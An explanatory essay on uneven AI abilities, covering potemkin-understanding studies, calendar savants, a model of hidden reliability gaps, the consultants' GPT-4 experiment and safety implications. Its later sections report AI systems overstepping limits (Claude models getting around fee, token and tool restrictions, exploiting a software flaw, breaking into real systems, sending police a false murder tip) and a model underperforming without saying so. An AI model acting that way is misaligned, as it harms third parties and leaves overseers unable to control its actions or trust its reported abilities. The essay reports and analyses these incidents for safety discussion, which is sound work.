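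To look for such cases, Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions as keystones. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and 94.2 per cent of the definitions were correct. The models then had to classify examples of the concepts, write new examples that met certain constraints, and edit existing ones. One task was to fill in a missing section of a haiku, and another was to invent a game in which one player has a strictly dominant strategy, meaning one that is best whatever the others do.

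In a separate experiment, each model wrote an example or a non-example of a concept, then judged in a new query whether its own text was an example. The table shows, as percentages, how often the models made mistakes on concepts they had defined correctly and how often their judgements contradicted what they had set out to write.

| | Classifying | Writing | Editing | Contradicting itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
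| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5 | 23 | 29 | 30.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5 | 39 | 52 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.5 | 38 | 36 | 6.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27 | 41 | 43 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4o | 26.5 | 38 | 35 | 32 |
| Llama 3.3 | 28.5 | 43 | 36 | 9.5 |
| Qwen2-VL | 33 | 62 | 52 | 6.5 |

Guessing would give 50 per cent in the classifying and contradiction columns. Mancoridis and colleagues double the figures in those columns so that guessing scores 1, which makes their published rates look higher. A critical post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, halves those figures but also halves the writing and editing figures, which had never been doubled, and so makes the writing and editing rates too low.

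According to the post, the results are some evidence that models generalise badly, but the study should have included a human baseline. The lack of one is the study's main weakness. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that they think no person who understood the concept would make, but they didn't give the tasks to people. They write that people "by construction" can't have potemkin understanding. That follows from how they define a keystone, but only an experiment could show that a correct definition is a keystone for people. It may not be, since many economics students can define a Nash equilibrium but fail to find one in an exam.

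Mancoridis and colleagues accept that one definition may not be enough, so they also tried requiring several correct classifications before crediting a model with the keystone. This improved the results only modestly. But to count as understanding the concept, a model then had to get ten more questions right. Someone who slipped on 5 per cent of questions would get all ten right about 60 per cent of the time.

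They also ran an automated test in which a model that answered an exam question correctly had to write five related questions, answer them and grade its answers. The grades were inconsistent with the answers about 31 per cent of the time. In one case, Claude correctly worked out that two people are third cousins if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers, but then rejected its own answer. Many people who know what second cousins are would probably hesitate over that question too.

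All of these models are old by late 2026, and nobody seems to have published a repeat with newer ones. The closest later evidence comes from Mineault and colleagues, who asked models for a chess application and got working code with invalid positions. They call this failure "alien" as well as wrong, because even a novice programmer would have checked that the puzzles worked.

### Failures with another cause

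The first step of the argument isn't always true of people. S.A., the man with severe aphasia, did no better than chance at understanding sentences but got full marks on a reasoning test that used no words. Judging his reasoning by his answers to spoken questions would have badly underestimated it. *In Prototypical Autism, the Genetic Ability to Learn Language Is Triggered by Structured Information* (Mottron, Ostrolenk and Gagnon, 2021) points out that some autistic children who hardly speak at preschool age use language correctly as adults. Their limited early speech didn't mean that they lacked the capacity for language.

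Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, argue that researchers should make the same allowance for models. They think researchers readily suspect that a model has succeeded without competence, but seldom consider that it may have failed despite being competent. They call this *anthropocentric bias* and describe three things that can hide a model's competence.

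A model may fail a test because the test requires an unrelated skill. Researchers can ask a model whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" is the better sentence, and tell it to answer 1 or 2. They can also measure which sentence the model assigns a higher probability, and models often score better this way. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a similar example of a model that can't answer a test about false beliefs in the required format, though its probabilities for different completions may show that it has the relevant ability.

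A model may also fail because it does too little computation. One experimental model was given a sentence to complete about someone who put glow sticks in jars and "had to get larger jars because the ___ were too big". It ranked "jars" higher when it ran few internal steps, and "glow sticks" higher when it ran more.

Finally, one process inside the model may interfere with another. Small networks trained on clock arithmetic (where 9 + 5 = 2) learned a general method, but answers they had memorised earlier interfered with it until further training removed them.

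It can be hard to tell whether such an excuse applies. Webb and colleagues reported that models matched or beat the average person at letter puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" Lewis and Mitchell then gave models a scrambled alphabet, and took their worse performance as evidence against a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that finding a letter's place in the new order requires counting, which models do badly without a programming tool. Millière and Rathkopf add that people have to keep count too, but can look back at the scrambled alphabet.

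Researchers can settle such a dispute by removing the suspected obstacle, for example by giving the model a tool for counting. If the model then solves the scrambled puzzles, counting was the problem. If it still fails, trouble with counting no longer explains the failure. Without such a check, a defender of the model could blame any failure on some obstacle of this kind.

This defence works best when a system can't take in the question or express the answer, as with S.A. and spoken sentences, or GPT-5 and pictures of boxes. It works much less well for potemkins. The models explained and applied the concepts in the same medium, text, so they could evidently read the questions and write answers. In one example, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme and then supplied a word that didn't rhyme. It correctly judged afterwards that the words didn't rhyme, so the failure is hard to blame on its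 tokens not representing sounds directly. Potemkins also occurred with concepts from game theory, which don't depend on sound.

Lack of computation is a better explanation, since most of the seven models answered without much reasoning. But DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, still got 39 per cent of the writing tasks and 52 per cent of the editing tasks wrong. Some of those failures probably reflect a faulty grasp of the concept.

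A fair judgement also has to allow for human slips. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses what the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls *anthropofabulation*, judging other minds against an exaggerated idea of human competence. For example, a researcher might expect a model to get every grammar question right but dismiss people's mistakes on the same questions as lapses of attention.

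### Successes with another cause

The opposite error is to assume that a model that passes an exam has the abilities a person would need to pass it. Mitchell points out that exams are designed for people who haven't memorised large parts of the internet. GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021, but much worse on later ones. A system can also rely on an irrelevant clue. One network was good at recognising malignant skin lesions partly because photographs of them often included a ruler.

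Suppose that a share $p$ of candidates understand a subject, that those who understand it pass with probability $a$, and that the others pass with probability $b$. Then

$$P(\text{understands} \mid \text{passes}) = \frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)b}$$

As an invented example, suppose half of a group of people understand the subject, $a$ is 95 per cent and $b$ is 5 per cent. Then 95 per cent of those who pass understand it. If models that don't understand the subject can pass 60 per cent of the time from memory, and the other numbers stay the same, the figure falls to 61 per cent on the same exam. The same calculation works for failures. With the first set of numbers, only 5 per cent of the people who fail understand the subject. If an awkward format makes 40 per cent of the models that understand it fail, and $b$ is still 5 per cent, that figure rises to 30 per cent.

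Calendar savants present the same problem in people, because they could name the right weekday for a date by memorising dates or by using rules. A year has only 14 possible calendars, since 1 January can fall on any of seven weekdays and the year may or may not be a leap year. The pattern normally repeats every 28 years.

O'Connor and Hermelin tested eight savants in 1983 for *Idiot savant calendrical calculators* (1984), whose title uses the term of the time. The savants were fastest on dates in that year, and became slower and less accurate on dates further in the past or future. O'Connor and Hermelin concluded that memory alone couldn't explain the skill. But greater familiarity with recent calendars could produce the same pattern. In three later experiments, Hermelin and O'Connor (1986) found that all the savants they tested could use at least some of the calendar's regularities, and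 that the more able ones could use all three they studied.

*Two Day-Date Processing Methods in an Autistic Savant Calendar Calculator* (De Marco, Iavarone and Santoro, 2015) describes FB, a young Italian man who apparently used both methods. He was right about 98 per cent of the time on 492 dates spread over 40 years. Past dates took him 3.3 seconds on average, however long ago they were, and often reminded him of something that had happened that day. Future dates took him 23.7 seconds on average, and he took longer the further away they were.

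De Marco and colleagues then gave FB pairs of dates linked by a calendar rule. If he was using the rule, the first date should have helped him with the second. His average time fell from 14.2 to 5.3 seconds for future dates, but there was no such effect for past dates. They also asked him for the dates of Easter, which the ordinary weekday rules can't predict. He knew 19 of 21 past Easters and none of 21 future ones. FB therefore seems to have remembered the past and calculated the future.

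Two savants can also get similar scores on an ordinary quiz about weekdays with very different knowledge. DG and RN, whom Kennedy and Squire studied in *An analysis of calendar performance in two autistic calendar savants*, were right about 82 and 78 per cent of the time on dates from the years they knew best. Kennedy and Squire think that both had memorised the 14 possible calendars. In another test, the researchers read out two dates from the same year with their weekdays, and asked about other dates in that year. DG got 98.7 per cent right, while RN got 18.3 per cent, barely better than guessing. DG even noticed when two dates and weekdays couldn't belong to the same year.

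Savants can organise their knowledge around rules, though few can state the rules they use. In *The structure of savant calendrical knowledge*, Heavey, Hermelin and colleagues asked savants to memorise lists of eight dates. The savants recalled 6.3 dates on average when the dates were 28 years apart, but only about 4 when they were 11 or 17 years apart. In *Explaining and inducing savant skills*, Snyder (2009) suggests that savants have access to raw information that other people's brains suppress, and don't learn rules at all. Snyder describes this idea as unproven, and it doesn't easily explain why a related date helped FB only with future dates.

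These savants use rules they can't explain, which is almost the reverse of what Mancoridis and colleagues found in models. The models explained concepts they couldn't reliably use, so they would pass an exam that asked only for definitions, which the savants would fail.

### No understanding, patchy understanding or an unfamiliar kind

A model that succeeds at one task in a subject but fails at another might have no understanding of the subject, a patchy understanding, or an unfamiliar kind of understanding. These possibilities lead to different predictions.

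| | How the model gets answers right | What further tests should find |
|---|---|---|
| No understanding | It has memorised them or relies on irrelevant clues | It fails on new questions, even after researchers remove other obstacles |
| Patchy understanding | It applies the concept in some settings but not others | It succeeds on some kinds of new question, fails on others and may contradict itself |
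| Unfamiliar understanding | It has a general method that people don't use | It succeeds on most new questions, and its errors follow from the method |

People can also reach correct answers by unfamiliar methods. *Veridical mapping in savant abilities, absolute pitch, and synesthesia* describes FC, an autistic man who works out which weekday a date falls on by thinking of weekdays as musical notes, with C for Monday and D for Tuesday. He got nine out of ten dates right for both the past and the future. His method is strange, but it would be odd to say that he can't really work out weekdays. Millière and Rathkopf use the term *mechanistic chauvinism* for dismissing a model's ability just because its method differs from people's. They argue that a model that has learned a general way to add is competent at addition, whether or not people add that way, but a model with a huge table of memorised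 sums is not.

A complete lack of understanding is hard to reconcile with what models can now do. A model that produces a new proof can't have memorised it, and GPT-6 Astra solved unfamiliar games that came without instructions. A model may still not understand a particular concept. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) warns against inferring a human-like mind from competence at tasks, and against inferring from the absence of such a mind that models only parrot text.

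Self-contradiction helps to distinguish the other two possibilities. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o contradicted themselves about 30 per cent of the time, so they can't have been applying one stable concept, familiar or not, which suggests patchy understanding. Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-R1 rarely contradicted themselves but made many mistakes, so they may have had consistent but wrong concepts. To find out, researchers could check whether a single rule predicts a model's mistakes, as the wrong syllable pattern "5-8-5" would predict a person's faulty haikus.

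Looking inside a model can provide more direct evidence. The small networks trained on clock arithmetic contained memorised answers and a general method at the same time, much as FB remembered some weekdays and calculated others. But Millière and Rathkopf warn that a mechanism researchers find in a large network may contribute little to the network's behaviour. A convincing study would therefore also involve disabling the mechanism and checking whether the answers change.

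The easiest missing evidence to collect is a human baseline for the potemkin tasks. If people who could define the concepts made 5 per cent as many mistakes as the models, the first step of the argument would hold for people, and the models' failures would look peculiar. If they made half as many, explaining a concept and using it would turn out to be separate skills in people too.

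## Are uneven abilities a reason for alarm?

A system can do harm whether or not it understands what it is doing. Some researchers think uneven abilities make AI more dangerous, because people misjudge what it can do or because it may have great skill without common sense. Others think the gaps make it safer, since a system with serious weaknesses may be unable to carry out a long harmful plan alone.

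Coey points out that a system's best performance matters most when one success is enough, and its worst when one failure can be catastrophic. By that reasoning, the danger from a model depends on how good its best attacks are if it helps hackers, and on how bad its worst mistakes are if it drives cars.

### Tests that take basic skills for granted

Employers, examiners, licensing bodies and supervisors assume that people who can do the hard parts of a job can also do the easy ones. A bar exam doesn't check whether candidates would make up a court case. A senior lawyer reading a trainee's brief will look hard at the argument, but may not check that every case it cites exists. Coey worries that AI may be uneven in ways our institutions can't handle, because those institutions developed around human unevenness.

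Morris and colleagues describe the same risk for individual users, who may see a model's best work, overestimate its weakest abilities and trust it too much. For example, Vafa and colleagues found that a more capable model can do worse on the questions people choose to give it.

Prunty and colleagues argue that organisations should worry more about whether they can predict a system's failures than about its average reliability. They would rather deploy a weaker system that fails on identifiable kinds of task than a more accurate one that fails unpredictably. If nobody knows where a system will fail, the organisation has to either check all of its work, which cancels much of the benefit, or accept a risk it can't estimate.

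### Gans's model of a user who can't see the gaps

The economist Joshua Gans has calculated what such hidden gaps cost a user. His model places all possible tasks on a line, with similar tasks close together. The AI system knows the right answer at scattered points. Between them, it estimates the answer from the nearest known ones on either side. The correct answers follow a rough random path, so an estimate becomes less reliable further from a known point. For a task at position $x$ between known points at $a$ and $b$, the expected squared error is

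$$\sigma^2(x) = \frac{(x-a)(b-x)}{b-a}$$

This is zero at either end of the gap and largest in the middle. Averaged over a gap of length $L$, it is $L/6$.

If the known points fall at random with an average density of $\lambda$, the average gap is $1/\lambda$ long. But the average task lies in a gap of length $2/\lambda$, because long gaps contain more tasks than short ones. Gans compares this to crossing a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but a person crossing the bridge walks 80 per cent of the distance on the long spans. The average length of the span they are standing on is therefore 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. For the same reason, the average error that users meet is $1/(3\lambda)$, twice the $1/(6\lambda)$ expected for a gap of average length.

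The user has to decide in advance whether to rely on the system for everything. Each task is worth $1 - \sigma^2(x)/q$ to them, where 1 is the value of a perfect answer and $q$ is the error at which they would do just as well without the system. When mistakes are costly or hard to check, $q$ is small. Gans's main result is that relying on the system is worthwhile only if

$$q \geq \frac{1}{3\lambda}$$

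A user who judged the system by its average gap would set the threshold at half that value and sometimes adopt a system that does them more harm than good.

When $q = 1/(3\lambda)$, relying on the system for everything gains nothing on average. According to Gans's formula, someone who could see the likely error on each task and used the system only where it helped would still gain about a third of the value of a perfect system. Showing users where a system is unreliable can therefore help them a lot, even if the system doesn't improve.

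Improving the system doesn't remove the unevenness. Doubling the number of supports under the bridge would shorten the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but 80 per cent of the walk would still be over the longer ones. In the model, errors shrink as knowledge becomes denser, but the long gaps stay just as long relative to the average. Gans suggests this helps explain why surprising failures persist while test scores improve.

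The error doubles when an evaluator's average gives every gap equal weight, but not when the test questions are a fair sample of what users ask. Real systems may also do better than the model implies, because developers have good reason to concentrate on the tasks users bring most often.

Gans's mathematics isn't specific to AI. A client who couldn't see the gaps in a human adviser's knowledge would face the same threshold. But people have a rough idea of where another person's gaps are likely to be, because they know many other people. The argument that misjudgement makes AI dangerous therefore depends on AI failing in a different pattern from people. Even gaps no deeper than a person's would be dangerous if they were in unexpected places. The danger should shrink as users learn what AI is usually bad at. Gans expects them to learn slowly when there are many kinds of task and reliability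 changes sharply between similar ones.

### The consultants' experiment

The experiment that gave the jagged frontier its name shows the harm that misjudging AI's abilities can do. In 2023, Dell'Acqua and colleagues recruited 758 consultants from Boston Consulting Group, about 7 per cent of the firm's consultants below management level. They gave 385 of them 18 product-development tasks that GPT-4 could do well. They gave the other 373 a business problem involving figures and interviews, which they had chosen because it was beyond GPT-4. Within each group, some consultants worked without AI, some used GPT-4, and some used GPT-4 after an introduction to writing prompts.

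| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Product tasks** | | | |
| Share completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Quality score | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Time taken | 84 minutes | 61 minutes | 65 minutes |
| **Business problem** | | | |
| Correct answers | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Coherence score | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |
| Time taken | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |

GPT-4 made the consultants faster on both the product tasks and the business problem. It improved their work on the product tasks but made them wrong more often on the business problem. MIT Sloan's *What is the jagged AI frontier?* reports an average drop of 19 percentage points in correct answers. The consultants were experienced in this kind of work, but they still couldn't tell that they should solve this problem without help.

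The coherence scores suggest that a supervisor might not have noticed either. Consultants who used GPT-4 gave more wrong answers, but their answers scored higher for coherence on average. The averages include correct answers, so they don't prove that the wrong ones were coherent.

Consultants who received the introduction to prompting did worse on the business problem than those who had only GPT-4, although a difference of 11 points between groups of this size could be due to chance. Kate Kellogg, one of the researchers, told MIT Sloan that organisations should give employees a trial period to learn where AI works well and get feedback on their performance. A trial period would address the problem more directly, because the consultants needed to know when to distrust GPT-4, which a lesson in writing prompts doesn't teach.

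The figures are out of date, since current models are far stronger than GPT-4 and may well solve the business problem. The experiment also measured the damage done when a system fails, not how often systems fail. It had no group that received wrong advice from a confident colleague. Such advice might have misled the consultants just as badly, so the results don't show that people trust AI more readily than each other.

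### Great skill without common sense

Uneven abilities might also be dangerous when everyone knows about them. Morris and colleagues describe a "Golem Problem", named after the clay servant of Jewish legend that obeys orders without understanding them. A model might be superhuman at programming or science but have little awareness of its context. If given a narrow goal, it could pursue it very effectively without anticipating the consequences.

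The danger depends on which abilities are strong and which are weak. Morris and colleagues imagine one model that is very persuasive but often wrong about facts, and another that is good at hacking but easy to trick into ignoring its safeguards. Coey's example is a model that can explain biological weapons well but is bad at judging whether the person asking means harm. A model that was brilliant at mathematics but bad at counting letters would be equally uneven but much less dangerous.

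This argument requires only a large difference in degree between AI and human unevenness. A brilliant chemist with terrible judgement would be as dangerous as an AI with the same skill and judgement, and for the same reason. AI may make the combination more common, because chemists train for years, giving teachers and colleagues a chance to notice poor judgement, and a model can learn the chemistry without any comparable process.

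### Lapses of ability or of restraint?

Recent incidents involving Claude look at first like examples of the Golem problem. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, or used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact.

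In the best-known case, on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working on an automated exercise in which it had to invent and perform tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page concerned an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and included a form for sending tips to the police. Claude filled it in, writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the page contained no description of the killer. The instructions prohibited creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms.

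Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them in October, and found that it had gone to spam.

A lack of common sense could plausibly explain the false tip, since hardly any adult would need a rule against inventing evidence in a murder case. But the Golem problem also involves exceptional skill, and filling in a form takes none. It is also unclear whether Claude lacked the relevant knowledge or failed to use it. One could ask the same model directly whether it is acceptable to send the police an invented tip. If it gave a sound answer, as the models that Wu and colleagues re-tested usually did, the failure would be one of performance rather than competence.

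Most of the other cases look like lapses of restraint. A model that finds a way around a fee or a limit on its tools has usually recognised that something is blocking it, so ignorance is a poor explanation. Anthropic said publicly that most of the behaviours were forms of "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. In September, Anthropic assessed more serious incidents, in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests, and blamed the models' recklessness and their tendency to explain away evidence that the systems were real.

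The two problems need different remedies. If a model causes harm because it can't foresee the consequences, better common sense should help. If it foresees them and carries on, greater ability could make things worse by giving it more ways around each obstacle. An ability profile wouldn't reveal this second problem, because it records what a system can do and not when it will stop. Many people also bend rules to finish a job, so the problem isn't unique to AI.

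### How gaps can protect people

Morris and colleagues also make the opposite case, that a very uneven system arguably poses a lower risk of acting beyond human control than one that is good at everything. The uneven system may be a specialist that can't carry out complex plans across several fields, so it depends on people to fill its gaps.

Coey's model of work in several steps shows why. If a plan succeeds only when every step does, and the steps are independent, its chance of success is

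$$P = q_1 \times q_2 \times \cdots \times q_n$$

where $q_i$ is the chance of completing step $i$. Suppose that a harmful plan has ten steps, and a system has a 99 per cent chance of completing nine of them but only a 5 per cent chance of completing the tenth. The plan will succeed 4.6 per cent of the time. A system with an 80 per cent chance at every step would succeed 10.7 per cent of the time, although its average across the steps is lower.

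The protection is weaker if someone helps the system. In Coey's model, people can take over the steps they do better, so each $q_i$ becomes the higher of the person's chance and the system's. A criminal who could manage the tenth step half the time would raise the chance of success from 4.6 to 46 per cent. Gaps may therefore prevent a system from causing a disaster alone but do little to stop people from misusing it.

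Repeated attempts also weaken the protection that a gap in abilities gives. A system that succeeds at a step 5 per cent of the time has a 92 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts. The protection lasts only if a failed attempt ends the plan, attracts attention or is hard for the system to recognise as a failure.

This argument doesn't depend on any difference between AI and people, since a person who couldn't do the tenth step would be stuck at the same point. The protection comes from weakness at a necessary step, and a system that was equally weak at everything would be safer still. Unevenness helps only in that a system with some dangerous strengths is safer if it also has the right weaknesses.

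### What happens when the gaps close

AI models' limited abilities already play a large part in judgements about their safety. In August 2026, Anthropic concluded that there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through *misalignment*, that is, by acting on aims their developers didn't intend. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed that conclusion in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. Their fairly brief review relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither.

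If the models' weaknesses are the main safeguard, that safeguard disappears as the models improve. In the ten-step example, raising the weakest step from 5 to 90 per cent would raise the plan's chance of success from 4.6 to 82 per cent, even if the other nine stayed the same. An improvement that looked minor on a long list of test scores could therefore matter a great deal. It could also come suddenly, if Mollick is right that AI's weaknesses tend to disappear in jumps.

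There are signs that the margin is shrinking. In February 2026 Anthropic had rated the same risk "very low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The later, higher rating doesn't prove that particular gaps had closed, since it could also reflect what the company had learned about its models' behaviour. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November and based on much greater access to Anthropic's data, provides more specific evidence. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research, the ability that might let models close their own gaps.

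Waiting for a model's weakest abilities to reach the human level would delay the warning, even though it seems cautious. Coey points out that by the time the weakest ability of a very uneven system matches people's, its average and best abilities will be far beyond theirs.

Morris and colleagues suggest that a large change in the jaggedness index, $J$, may be an early sign of danger, because it can mean that some abilities are getting further ahead of the rest. They also suggest that a model whose abilities become stronger and more even, which would lower $J$, may be gaining the ability to carry out complex plans. Since both a rise and a fall in $J$ could be warnings, the index wouldn't be enough on its own. Evaluators would also need to look at which abilities had changed and whether a harmful plan would require them.

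They would also need to know that the low scores were real. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models had done worse on some work without saying so. A model that scores poorly may therefore be capable of doing better. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists a related limitation, that its models may be better at acting covertly than the company believes. Before relying on a weakness as a safeguard, evaluators could test whether it persists when they describe the task differently, give the model better tools or train it specifically to do well.
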